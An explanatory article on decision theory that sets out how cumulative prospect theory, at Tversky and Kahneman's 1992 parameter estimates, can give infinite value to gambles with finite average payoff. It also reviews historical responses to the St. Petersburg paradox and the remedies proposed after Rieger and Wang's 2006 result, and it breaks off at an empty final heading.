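# Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox: Rieger and Wang's result

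## The paradox and the theories of risky choice, 1738 to 1992

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is the leading descriptive theory of choice under risk, meaning that it describes how people choose between gambles rather than how they should. Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang showed in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2006) that CPT can assign infinite value to a gamble whose average payoff is finite. This happens at the parameter values that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated when they introduced the theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992).

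Infinite values for gambles first came up in 1713, over a coin game, and mathematicians and economists changed the theory of choice more than once to get rid of them. By 1974 expected utility theory, the older rival of CPT, had a guarantee of finite values for every gamble on gains with a finite average payoff, which CPT lacks.

### The coin game and Bernoulli's answer

Toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the St. Petersburg lottery pays $2^n, and the chance of it happening on toss n is 2^-n. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, each payoff weighted by its probability. Here it is

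(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows past any limit. Someone who judged gambles by expected value alone would therefore give everything they own for one play. Yet half of all plays pay $2, and only one in sixteen pays more than $16.

Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem in a letter of 1713. His cousin Daniel answered it in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), published in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, the city that gave the paradox its name. In their version the prizes are half as large (1, 2, 4 ducats and so on), and Nicolas observed that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats. Daniel proposed averaging the utility of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the owner's existing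 wealth, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. The game is then worth two ducats to a man who owns nothing, about three to a man with ten ducats, and about six to a man with a thousand.

Bernoulli also printed a 1728 letter in which the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer described much the same idea. In one version, sums above 2^24 ducats bring no further satisfaction, and the game is worth 13 ducats. In the other, satisfaction grows with the square root of money, and the game is worth about 2.9 ducats.

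Cramer's square root is a power function, the type that most later work uses. The power function v(x) = x^0.88 is much less curved than a square root, but it still gives the gamble a finite value when the probabilities are left unchanged. Toss n contributes 2^-n · 2^(0.88n) = 2^(-0.12n). Each term is about 92% of the one before it, so the sum converges, to about 11.5. The certainty equivalent, the sure amount that has the same value as the gamble, is 11.5^(1/0.88), or about $16.

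### Menger's objection and Arrow's guarantee

The Viennese mathematician Karl Menger noticed that larger prizes can bring the paradox back. Suppose the lottery pays 4^n instead of 2^n and utility is x^0.8, an example that Rieger and Wang use. Toss n then contributes 2^-n · 4^(0.8n) = 2^(0.6n) to expected utility, so the terms grow and the sum is infinite again. With Bernoulli's logarithm, expected utility is also infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. In Menger's own game, which Ole Peters describes in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), heads on toss n multiplies the player's wealth by e^(2^n). This raises the logarithm of wealth by 2^n, so each toss adds 1 to expected utility, just as each toss adds 1 to the expected payoff in the original game.

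The same construction works for any utility function with no upper bound, because for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2^n. If a gamble pays that prize with probability 2^-n, every term of the sum is at least 1, so the expected utility is infinite. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, as in Cramer's first version. He wrote the argument in 1923, but according to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, a journal editor rejected it for having too many formulas, and it appeared only in 1934.

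Peters argues that Menger made a mathematical mistake. Under Bernoulli's method, paying one's whole fortune for a ticket brings an infinite loss of utility, and according to Peters, Menger forgot to set that loss against the infinite gain. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, rejects this criticism. The dispute is about what a player would pay for a ticket and does not affect the divergent sum, which is all that matters for the comparison with CPT.

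Economists did not much like the conclusion, since logarithms and powers are the most convenient utility functions and neither is bounded. Kenneth Arrow remarked in 1974 that Menger's result "clearly meets with a good deal of resistance". He also found a way to keep unbounded functions by restricting the gambles. No person or firm can offer a lottery with infinite expected value, so it is reasonable to require finite expected utility only for gambles whose expected value is finite. A concave utility function, one that gets flatter as money increases, is enough to ensure this.

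For gains the proof takes one step. Let u be the utility function and m the expected value of the gamble. A concave function never rises above its tangent line, so draw the tangent at m:

u(x) ≤ u(m) + u′(m)·(x − m) for every prize x.

Now average both sides over the gamble. The average of x − m is zero, and what remains is

expected utility ≤ u(m),

which is a finite number. (Nor can expected utility fall to minus infinity, because no gain has a utility below u(0).) It also follows that the certainty equivalent never exceeds the expected value. And any lottery of Menger's kind that defeats a concave function must have an infinite expected value itself, so Arrow's restriction removes all of them at once.

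Rieger and Wang also state the proposition for losses, where it can fail. A concave function may fall like −x² as losses grow, and a gamble with a finite average loss can have an infinite average squared loss. Nothing below depends on that case. Concavity does not guarantee finite expected utility unless the gamble's expected value is also finite. The function x − e^(-x) is strictly concave, but it is so nearly straight for large x that the original St. Petersburg lottery still has infinite expected utility under it.

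### Why probabilities needed weights

The theorem rules out choices that many people make. Someone whose certainty equivalent never exceeds the expected value will not pay a dollar for a lottery ticket that returns fifty cents on average. Plenty of people do, and many of them also buy insurance, which costs more than the average loss it covers. Concave utility explains why they buy insurance but not why they buy lottery tickets.

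Tversky and Kahneman found both habits in the same small group of students. The median student treated a 5% chance of winning $100 as worth $14, nearly three times its expected value, and a 5% chance of losing $100 as no better than a sure loss of $8. With likely gains and losses the pattern turned round: the students were cautious about gains and took risks to avoid losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. The stakes were low, but Tversky and Kahneman point to an experiment in Beijing by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, whose best-paid subjects earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those subjects still priced 5% chances at three times their expected value on average. (They were naming selling prices, which tend to run higher than values inferred from choices.)

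Overweighting of small probabilities explains why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In 1990, Prelec reported a pair of choices that supports this explanation without any assumption about the shape of the value function v. Most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also prefer a 1% chance of $30,000 combined with a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. In the first choice, they value a second percentage point of probability more than raising the prize on a 1% chance from $20,000 to $30,000. In the second, they value that same increase in the prize more than a thirty-fourth percentage point. The step from 1% to 2% therefore counts for more than the step from 33% to 34%.

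Menger had guessed the reverse, that most people underrate very small probabilities. Rieger and Wang list underweighting of small probabilities and overweighting of large ones among the theory's features, but this is a slip, since the paragraph just before their list gives the correct direction.

### How the theory values a gamble

CPT values gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually a person's present position, instead of valuing total wealth. The value function v is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses. The extra steepness represents loss aversion. For an even chance of winning or losing, the students wanted a possible gain about twice the possible loss. With v alone, the theory would wrongly predict that people avoid lottery tickets and go without insurance, because concavity for gains discourages long shots and convexity for losses encourages people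 to risk a loss. The weighting function w has to overcome both effects to explain why people buy tickets and insurance.

That function turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. It does not act on the probability of each prize separately. For a gain x, the decision weight is

w(chance of getting x or more) − w(chance of getting more than x).

The subjective value of a gamble on gains is the sum of v(x) times decision weight over all its prizes. The theory treats losses the same way, except that it applies a separate weighting function to the probability of a result at least as bad. If w(p) = p, every decision weight equals the probability, and the rule reduces to expected utility with v as the utility function.

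Weighting cumulative probabilities fixes a fault in the first version of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and which weighted each probability separately. That version covered only gambles with at most two nonzero outcomes. Fennema and Wakker (1997), in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, extend it in the obvious way to a gamble with twenty equally likely outcomes, from a loss of $10 to a gain of $180 in steps of $10. If a 5% chance gets a weight above 0.05, all twenty outcomes are overweighted, and the theory values the gamble above a sure $85, its average, although hardly anyone would prefer the gamble.

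Weighting each probability separately can also make a gamble seem better than a sure amount it can never exceed. If a gamble has a hundred different prizes between $90 and $100, each with a 1% chance, and each chance gets a weight of 0.055, the weights add up to 5.5 and the gamble is valued above a sure $100. Economists call such a gamble dominated, and recommending it counts against a theory. The 1979 version of prospect theory relied on people noticing and discarding dominated options before they valued the rest.

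Cumulative weights need no such rescue. In a gamble on gains they always add up to w(1) − w(0) = 1, because the intermediate terms cancel. Regrouping the sum shows why dominance holds as well. With the prizes in rising order, and x₀ = 0, the subjective value equals the sum of

[v(xᵢ) − v(xᵢ₋₁)] · w(chance of getting xᵢ or more).

Moving probability from a worse prize to a better one can only raise those chances. Since w is increasing, the total cannot fall.

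### The 1992 functions and estimates

For gains, Tversky and Kahneman used

v(x) = x^α and w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Their 25 subjects were graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford without special training in decision theory, who came for three one-hour sessions and received a flat $25. A computer showed a gamble with two outcomes, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then repeated the choices with seven more closely spaced amounts. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused. There were 28 gambles on gains and 28 on losses, with probabilities from 1% to 99% and no outcome larger than $400.

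Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curves to each student separately and reported the medians. For gains, α was 0.88 and γ was 0.61. For losses, the exponent of v was also 0.88 and the weighting parameter was 0.69. Losses counted 2.25 times as much as equal gains. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055, a 10% chance gets 0.186, an even chance gets 0.42, and a 90% chance gets 0.71.

Consider a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 1%, $100 with probability 9%, and otherwise nothing.

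| Prize | Chance of this much or more | w of that chance | Decision weight | v(prize) | Weight × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0553 | 0.0553 | 436.5 | 24.1 |
| $100 | 0.10 | 0.1863 | 0.1310 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| $0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8137 | 0 | 0 |

The subjective value is just under 32, and the certainty equivalent is about $51, compared with an expected value of $19. With the same v and plain probabilities, the certainty equivalent would be about $13, which is below $19, as the tangent line implies. Nearly all of the difference between the two certainty equivalents comes from the top prize, whose weight is five and a half times its probability, compared with about one and a half times for the $100 prize.

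The multiple keeps growing as the probability shrinks. By the same formula, it is more than 14 at one in a thousand and more than 200 at one in a million, though no student faced odds that small. Tversky and Kahneman recommended their formula as a good approximation between 5% and 95%, and they warned that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them altogether. The fit is already loose at 1%. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at $12, while the median parameters give about $7 and $15.

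Still, the formula has a value at every probability, and a lottery with endlessly many prizes uses all of them. Arrow's proof averaged the tangent line with plain probabilities. Once the weights outgrow the probabilities without limit, a finite expected value no longer puts a ceiling on the total, and the St. Petersburg lottery itself has infinite subjective value again whenever α is at least as large as γ, as Pavlo Blavatskyy found in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*

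## When the theory gives infinite values: the results of 2004 to 2006

### Blavatskyy's calculation

In the St. Petersburg lottery, the chance of winning $2^n or more is 2^(1−n), and the chance of winning more than $2^n is 2^-n. The prize $2^n therefore gets the decision weight w(2^(1−n)) − w(2^-n). Blavatskyy simplified this by noting that the denominator of Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function approaches 1 as p goes to zero, so that w(p) is close to p^γ for tiny p. Since the prize has the value 2^(αn), toss n then contributes about

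(2^γ − 1) · 2^((α − γ)n)

to the subjective value. If α is below γ, the contributions shrink by a constant factor and the sum is finite. If α equals γ they level off at a positive number, and if α is above γ they grow, so in both cases the sum is infinite. With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, each contribution is eventually 2^0.27, or about 1.21, times the one before. (The exact formula gives 1.07, 0.44, 0.52, 0.69, 0.94 and 1.25 for the first six tosses.)

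One more toss doubles the prize and halves the chance. Doubling the prize multiplies its value by 1.84, while halving a tiny chance multiplies its weight by only 0.655, so the weighted value is multiplied by 1.21. With unweighted probabilities, the second factor would be 0.5 and the product 0.92.

In a chapter of *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences* written with Maik Dierkes, Sejdiu (2019) turns this comparison into a test for any continuous, increasing v and w. The St. Petersburg lottery has a finite value if the ratio w(p/2)/w(p), for p near zero, is smaller than the ratio v(x/2)/v(x) for very large x. Sejdiu and Dierkes also state that the value is always infinite when the two ratios are equal (unless both equal 0 or 1). This is true of the 1992 functions but not in general. Suppose v(x) = √x and w(p) behaves like √p/(ln p)² near zero. Both ratios then approach 0.707, but the contribution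 of toss n shrinks like 1/n², so the sum is finite.

Capping the prizes makes the lottery's value under the theory finite, but still unreasonably high. Sejdiu caps the prize at $2^30, roughly a billion dollars, which reduces the lottery's expected value to $31. With the 1992 parameter estimates, the certainty equivalent is still about $2,900.

Blavatskyy circulated the calculation as a working paper in July 2004 and published it in *Management Science* in 2005. Rieger and Wang submitted their article in October 2004. They acknowledge that Blavatskyy had independently found some of their results for discrete lotteries, which have a list of separate prizes. They also cover continuous payoffs and examine what happens when the expected value is finite.

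### The condition for gambles with a finite average

Arrow's restriction to gambles with a finite expected value rules out the St. Petersburg lottery. Rieger and Wang's first theorem gives the condition under which the same restriction is enough to keep CPT values finite.

The theorem assumes that v is continuous and increasing, concave for gains and convex for losses. For large gains v must grow like x^α, in the sense that v(x)/x^α approaches a positive number, and for large losses it must fall like −|x|^β. Each weighting function must rise continuously from 0 to 1, and its slope near zero must behave like that of p^γ for gains and p^δ for losses. If α < γ and β < δ, then every gamble with a finite expected value has a finite subjective value. The shape of v over everyday sums does not matter, because only very large gains and losses can make the subjective value infinite. The 1992 estimates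 violate both conditions, since α = 0.88 exceeds γ = 0.61 and β = 0.88 exceeds δ = 0.69.

To prove the theorem, Rieger and Wang cut the gamble into pieces with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, going outwards from zero. Let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be the payoffs at which the pieces end, so that the chance of exceeding xᵢ is 2^-i. Since the average payoff m is finite, these endpoints cannot run away too fast: xᵢ · 2^-i can never exceed m, so xᵢ is at most m · 2^i. The value of any payoff in piece i is then at most a constant times 2^(αi). The decision weight of the whole piece is at most a constant times 2^(-γi). Each piece therefore contributes at most a constant times 2^((α−γ)i), and the sum converges if α < γ. (The printed proof bounds each piece by its near end instead of its far end, which makes the inequality point the wrong way. Shifting the index by one repairs it.)

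There is a shorter route for gains. The chance of exceeding x is at most m/x, since otherwise the payoffs above x would by themselves push the average above m. For continuous payoffs the regrouped sum that shows dominance becomes an integral,

subjective value = ∫ v′(x) · w(chance of exceeding x) dx,

which Barberis and Huang (2007), in *Stocks as Lotteries*, derive by integration by parts. For large x, v′(x) is roughly a multiple of x^(α−1), and the weight is at most a multiple of x^-γ. The integrand is therefore at most a multiple of x^(α−γ−1), and the area under that curve is finite when α < γ.

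Barberis and Huang studied share prices and assumed a finite variance as well as a finite average. The chance of exceeding x then falls at least as fast as a multiple of 1/x², so the subjective value is finite if α < 2γ. The 1992 estimates easily satisfy this condition. With Tversky and Kahneman's functions and these estimates, a gamble on gains can have an infinite subjective value only if its variance is infinite.

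The bound m/x also explains why Blavatskyy's condition for the St. Petersburg lottery applies to all gambles with a finite average. If every prize in that lottery is multiplied by m, the chance of winning at least x is never below m/x (or is 1, if x is small). The enlarged lottery therefore dominates every gamble on gains whose average is m, and CPT never values a dominated gamble more highly than the one that dominates it. If α < γ, the enlarged lottery has a finite value, and so does every gamble it dominates.

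### A gamble with an average payoff of $5

Rieger and Wang use a gamble with a heavy tail to show that the condition cannot be relaxed. Every payoff is above $1, and the chance of a payoff above x is x^(−k), so it falls only as a power of x. The density is k · x^(−k−1). If k is above 1, the expected value is finite and equals k/(k − 1).

Substituting x^-k into the integral for the subjective value gives an integrand that behaves like x^(α−1−γk) at large x, so the integral is finite only if γk is above α. With the 1992 estimates, k must be above 0.88/0.61, or about 1.44. For any k above 1 and up to about 1.44, the gamble has a finite expected value but an infinite subjective value.

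| k | Expected value | Certainty equivalent, plain probabilities | Certainty equivalent, 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 | $1.9 | $3.8 |
| 1.5 | $3 | $2.7 | $40 |
| 1.25 | $5 | $4.0 | infinite |
| 1.1 | $11 | $6.2 | infinite |

The third column stays below the second, as Arrow's theorem requires. The values in the last column are absurd even before they become infinite. At k = 1.5, the theory predicts that someone would choose a gamble over a sure $39, even though the gamble pays $3 on average and more than $10 only about 3% of the time.

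At k = 1.25 the sum diverges slowly. If no payoff can exceed a million dollars, the certainty equivalent is about $48. It rises to about $140 with a cap of a billion and about $380 with a cap of a trillion, while the expected value rises only from $4.87 to just under $5. Ruling out infinite payoffs therefore doesn't solve the problem, because even with the million-dollar cap, the theory values a ticket with an average payoff of less than $5 at about $48.

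The published proof has some slips in its constants. Rieger and Wang write the density as a multiple of x^-q, where q = k + 1, and give the mean as 1/(2 − q), which is negative for every q they allow. It should be (q − 1)/(q − 2). The constant in their cumulative distribution is also wrong. These errors do not affect the exponents, which determine whether the integral converges. Their closing example uses q = 3, α = 3/4 and γ = 1/4, an unlucky choice because elsewhere in the article they prove that Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function is not always increasing when γ is 0.25 or less. Using the 1992 estimates would make the same point without this problem.

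When α equals γ, every power-law gamble with a finite average has a finite subjective value, but a gamble with a slightly heavier tail can have a finite average and an infinite subjective value. If the chance of exceeding a large x is 1/(x · (ln x)^s), with s above 1 but no greater than 1/α, the average is finite because s is above 1. The subjective value is the integral of roughly 1/(x · (ln x)^(αs)), which is infinite because αs is at most 1. So a finite average guarantees a finite subjective value only if α is strictly below γ.

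If the payoffs are losses instead, the threshold for k is 0.88/0.69, or about 1.28, so the gamble with k = 1.25 has a subjective value of minus infinity. CPT predicts that a person would accept a sure loss of any size to avoid this gamble, whose average loss is $5. If a gamble has tails this heavy on both sides, its value under CPT is undefined, because it would be infinity minus infinity.

A player can build such a gamble out of fair bets, so nobody needs to sell it. Suppose someone takes $100 to a fair game, bets $1 at a time, and plans to stop once their money has fallen to a fifth of its highest level so far. The player leaves with $100 on average and cannot lose more than about $80. The chance of leaving with more than x falls like x^-1.25, so at the 1992 estimates the plan has infinite subjective value. In *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, Hu and Zhou (2026)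 contrast fair games, where a player who chooses when to stop may reach infinite values, with games that favour the house, where the best attainable value is finite for a wide range of parameters.

A house edge makes large winnings much rarer. If a player with unlimited credit wins each $1 bet with probability p, where p is less than one half, the chance of ever being n dollars ahead is (p/(1 − p))^n. For a bet on red at American roulette, p is 18/38, so the chance of ever being $100 ahead is about one in 38,000. This chance falls exponentially as n grows, and raising it to the power γ does not overweight it enough to make the value infinite.

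### Why concavity no longer suffices

Under CPT, the tangent line in Arrow's proof still lies above v, so the subjective value is at most a constant plus a multiple of the average payoff, calculated with decision weights instead of probabilities. But this weighted average can be infinite even when the expected value is finite. For the power-law gamble, it is infinite whenever k is at or below 1/γ, or about 1.64.

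Concavity still helps a little. If k is between 1.44 and 1.64, the weighted average payoff is infinite, but the subjective value is finite because x^0.88 grows more slowly than x. Below 1.44, the value function is not concave enough to offset the weights, so the subjective value is infinite too. As Blavatskyy puts it, the value function has to be concave relative to the weighting function, not merely concave.

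Rieger and Wang attribute the infinite values to the infinite slope of w at zero. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, express the same property as a ratio, stating that w(p)/p grows without limit as p goes to zero, both for Tversky and Kahneman's function and for Prelec's, the main alternative. If the slope were finite, w(p) would be at most some fixed multiple of p. The subjective value of a gamble on gains would then be at most the same multiple of its expected utility, and Arrow's guarantee would hold again.

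With a concave v and a finite expected value, the theory can therefore give an infinite value only if the weighting function w has an infinite slope at zero, but an infinite slope does not always lead to one. The function p^0.9 has an infinite slope at zero, yet with α = 0.88 it gives a finite value to every gamble on gains with a finite expected value. Sejdiu therefore argues that the ratio w(p/2)/w(p) is more informative than the slope. Tversky and Kahneman's function and Prelec's both have infinite slopes at zero, but as p approaches zero, the ratio approaches 0.655 for Tversky and Kahneman's function with γ = 0.61 and 1 for Prelec's.

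### Prelec's function

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived the formula

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^θ), with θ between 0 and 1,

from assumptions about how people choose. On a graph it looks much like Tversky and Kahneman's curve. Near zero it is quite different, and Prelec regarded its behaviour there as perhaps its most interesting feature. As p shrinks, the weights of p and 2p become almost equal, which matches the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. With θ = 0.65, the value used in the article's graph of small probabilities, one chance in a million gets 83% of the weight of two chances in a million. It gets a weight of about 0.0040, compared with 0.0002 under the 1992 function.

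Rieger and Wang say their results cover Prelec's function, but for gains this depends on an unusual convention. In their integral, they apply w to the chance of getting a given gain or less, instead of the chance of getting at least that gain. For a very large gain, the chance of getting that amount or less is close to 1, so the theorem depends on how w behaves near 1. There, Prelec's function approaches 1 like 1 − (1 − p)^θ, which is the kind of power behaviour the theorem requires, with θ in the role of γ.

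However, their formula for separate prizes follows the normal convention, even though they present the integral as a generalisation of that formula. For Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the discrepancy changes only a constant and leaves the condition α < γ the same, because the function approaches its limit near 1 with the same exponent γ that it has near zero.

With Prelec's function the answer changes completely. Compare it with p^ε for some small positive ε, and write L for −ln p, which grows without limit as p goes to zero. Then

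w(p)/p^ε = exp(εL − L^θ).

Because θ is below 1, εL eventually outgrows L^θ, however small ε is, and the ratio goes to infinity. The function thus falls to zero more slowly than any power of p, as if its exponent γ were zero, so no positive α can be smaller than γ. Sejdiu shows that under the normal convention, the St. Petersburg lottery has an infinite value for every power function x^α with α above zero, including Cramer's square root.

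A gamble can have infinite value under cumulative prospect theory even if its expected value and variance are finite. With a power value function and Prelec's weights, the integrand for the power-law gamble is x^(α−1) · exp(−(k ln x)^θ), and its integral is infinite for every k. At k = 10, the average payoff is $1.11 and the chance of getting more than $10 is one in ten billion, but the gamble is still worth more than any sure sum under the theory.

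For losses, both versions apply w to the chance of doing at least as badly, so whether the theorem applies depends on how w behaves near zero. Prelec's function does not meet the theorem's assumptions there.

Lighter tails can keep the value finite, depending on θ. If a payoff is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the chance that it exceeds x falls roughly like exp(−c(ln x)²) for some positive c, which is faster than any power of x. Prelec's function turns this chance into a weight of about exp(−c^θ · (ln x)^(2θ)). If θ is above one half, the exponent 2θ is above 1, so the weight still falls faster than any power of x and the subjective value is finite. If θ is below one half, the weight falls too slowly to offset the growth of x^α, and even a lognormal payoff has an infinite subjective value.

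## The proposed remedies and how they fared after 2006

Rieger and Wang ended their article with four ways to keep CPT values finite: exclude gambles with heavy tails, keep α below γ, put a ceiling on the value function, or replace the weighting function. All four work mathematically, but each has a drawback.

### Excluding the gambles

If payoffs have an upper limit, the subjective value of a gamble cannot exceed the value of that limit, because the decision weights add up to 1. If payoffs are unlimited but their density falls faster than every power of the payoff x, as it does for a normal distribution, the subjective value is still finite for any weighting function that behaves like a power of the probability p near zero.

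Rieger and Wang were not satisfied with this restriction, because someone searching for the best gamble under some constraint may still end up with an infinite value. For example, a seller might offer lottery tickets that all pay out $5 on average. With the 1992 estimates, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 is worth about $41 to a buyer, and a one-in-a-million chance of $5 million is worth about $350. Each further thousandfold cut in the chance, with the prize raised to match, multiplies the value by about eight. Every ticket has a finite value, but there is no best one, and a risk-neutral seller could raise the expected profit per ticket without limit.

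Finite values can also be far from what people pay, and the $2,900 price for the St. Petersburg lottery capped at 2^30 dollars is an extreme case. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, tested games with much lower caps. Thirty people in Magdeburg decided whether to pay their own money to play each of nine games, and one of each person's decisions counted for real. A game with at most N tosses paid 2^n euros if the first head came on toss n, and nothing if no head came. It therefore paid N euros on average, and cost 25 cents less. Acceptance was 87% for the one-toss and two-toss games, then fell with every extra toss, to 53% at five tosses and 17% at nine.

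With the 1992 estimates, the nine-toss game has a certainty equivalent of about €21, so everyone should have bought it at €8.75. The same value function without probability weights gives about €7.80, which is consistent with most people's refusal to buy. Even with loss aversion applied to the fee, the 1992 estimates imply that people refuse the one-toss game and accept the nine-toss game, the reverse of what most did. Sejdiu also cites experiments by Hayden and Platt, in which real-money bids were typically less than twice the smallest prize and hardly changed when the experimenters capped the game.

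*The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, a follow-up by Cox, Kroll and colleagues, used losses instead. Fifteen students could receive N euros for accepting a game in which they then had to pay 2^n euros. Refusals again became more common as the games got longer, rising from 40% at one toss to 67% at three. Here CPT predicts that people will refuse the long games, because it overweights the rare large losses. Overweighting therefore fits people's reluctance to risk a large loss in these games, but not their lack of interest in the large prizes.

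### Keeping α below γ

Rieger and Wang checked published estimates to see whether α is below γ, as their theorem requires. Besides Tversky and Kahneman's, they collected estimates by Camerer and Ho, Tversky and Fox, Wu and Gonzalez, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Pinto, and Kilka and Weber.

| Study | Exponent of v | Weighting parameter | Weighting parameter minus exponent (must be positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
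| Wu and Gonzalez, gains | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.19 |
| Camerer and Ho | 0.37 | 0.56 | +0.19 |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto | 0.77 | 0.67 or 0.55 | −0.10 or −0.22 |
| Tversky and Fox | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, losses | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| Abdellaoui, losses | 0.92 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 0.88 | 0.61 | −0.27 |
| Abdellaoui, gains | 0.89 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| Kilka and Weber | 0.76–1.00 | 0.30–0.51 | −0.25 to −0.70 |

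Wu and Gonzalez's estimates give the St. Petersburg lottery a believable price of about $16. Camerer and Ho's estimates also meet the condition, but they come from a model that weights each probability separately, as the 1979 theory did.

Much more evidence is now available, and it puts the average almost exactly on the boundary. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. Their pooled estimate of α for gains is 0.67, and their pooled γ, for gains and losses together, is 0.68. The margin of 0.01 is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The medians of the unadjusted estimates for gains, 0.75 and 0.67, violate the condition. (About 40% of the estimates also come from Prelec's family of weighting functions, most of them from versions that give the St. Petersburg lottery an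 infinite value for every positive α.)

Whether a study meets the condition depends partly on how the experimenters ask their questions. Some studies ask people to choose between two gambles, while others, including Tversky and Kahneman's, use lists of sure amounts. After adjusting for other differences, Imai and colleagues find that lists are associated with an α about 0.25 higher and a γ about 0.17 lower. Both differences move the estimates towards the range where a gamble can have infinite value. Imai and colleagues warn that these associations may not be causal, though they cite an experiment that supports a causal effect on γ. *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017) found that the parameters also differ significantly among 53 countries, and that the differences are partly related to economic and cultural conditions.

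Meeting the condition narrowly would not help much. With the 1992 formulas, α = 0.67 and γ = 0.68 give the St. Petersburg lottery a finite value, but the certainty equivalent is about $770. Sejdiu finds a milder version of the problem at α = 0.50 and γ = 0.61. The unlimited game has a finite value, but with any cap between 2^7 and 2^29 dollars, the theory values the game above its average payoff.

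### Putting a ceiling on the value function

If v has an upper limit, no gamble on gains can be worth more than that limit, whatever the weights. Menger had given the same answer earlier. Rieger and Wang suggest changing v only for very large gains and losses.

The ceiling has to be surprisingly low to give sensible prices. If v is x^0.88 up to 2^30 dollars and flat from there on, the unlimited St. Petersburg lottery has the same value as the game capped at 2^30 dollars, so the price is still $2,900. To bring it down to about $25 with the 1992 weights, v must become flat at about $500, which means that a person would value winning $5 million no more than winning $500.

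Value functions that approach a ceiling smoothly have the same problem. De Giorgi and Hens proposed v(x) = 1 − e^(−cx), multiplied by a constant, with c at about 0.2. If x is in dollars, as Sejdiu assumes, a gain of $20 already has 98% of the greatest possible value. With the 1992 weights, a person would then prefer a sure $13 to a 99% chance of a billion dollars. A smaller c only moves the problem to larger sums. At c = 0.001, the person would prefer a sure $2,500 to the same gamble. Cox and colleagues say bounded utility replaces one paradox with another, because it implies implausible caution at large stakes.

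### A weighting function with a finite slope

Rieger and Wang preferred to leave v alone and replace w with a cubic polynomial:

w(p) = p + (3 − 3b)/(a² − a + 1) · (p³ − (a + 1)p² + ap), with a and b between 0 and 1.

The curve crosses the diagonal at p = a, where overweighting turns into underweighting, and b is its smallest slope. No polynomial of lower degree has the required shape, concave at first and then convex. The cubic also increases everywhere, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's function decreases over some probabilities when γ is below about 0.28, so raising the chance of a prize can lower its weight. Most published estimates of γ are at least 0.3, so this seldom matters.

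At a = b = 1/2, the formula simplifies to 2p − 3p² + 2p³, which has a slope of 2 at zero. A one-in-a-million chance therefore gets a weight of twice its probability, compared with about 219 times under the 1992 function. With α = 0.88, the power-law gamble that pays $5 on average is worth about $5.90, instead of the infinite value it had under the 1992 weights, and the St. Petersburg lottery is worth about $29. However, the guarantee covers only gambles with a finite expected value. Menger's prizes of 4^n, valued by x^0.8, still produce an infinite sum.

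The weaker weights undo part of what the weighting function was for. For the 5% chance of $100 that the median student valued at $14, Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives $10, and the cubic gives less than $7. For rarer prizes the cubic predicts no gambling at all. If a ticket offers a chance p of a prize X, a person will pay its average payoff only if

w(p) · X^α ≥ (pX)^α, or w(p) ≥ p^α.

With the cubic weighting function and α = 0.88, this fails once p is below about one in 300. A person would refuse a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, even at a fair price. By the same calculation for losses, they would not buy fairly priced insurance against a risk that rare.

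A weighting function with a finite slope at zero can explain why people buy real lottery tickets if it is steeper than the cubic, but it then gives the St. Petersburg game a rather high value. For a person to accept a fair ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the slope at zero must be at least 5.2, whereas the slope of the cubic never reaches 4. If the ticket returns only half its price on average, the slope must be nearly 10. With that slope, the St. Petersburg lottery is worth at most about $210, as long as w(p) never exceeds the slope times p.

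With a power value function, any remedy that makes the St. Petersburg lottery's value finite, including the condition that α stay below γ, must also make people refuse fair tickets at some sufficiently small chance of winning. For people to buy fair tickets at every chance, however small, w(p) ≥ p^α would have to hold all the way to zero, and the lottery's value would again be infinite.

### The common ratio effect

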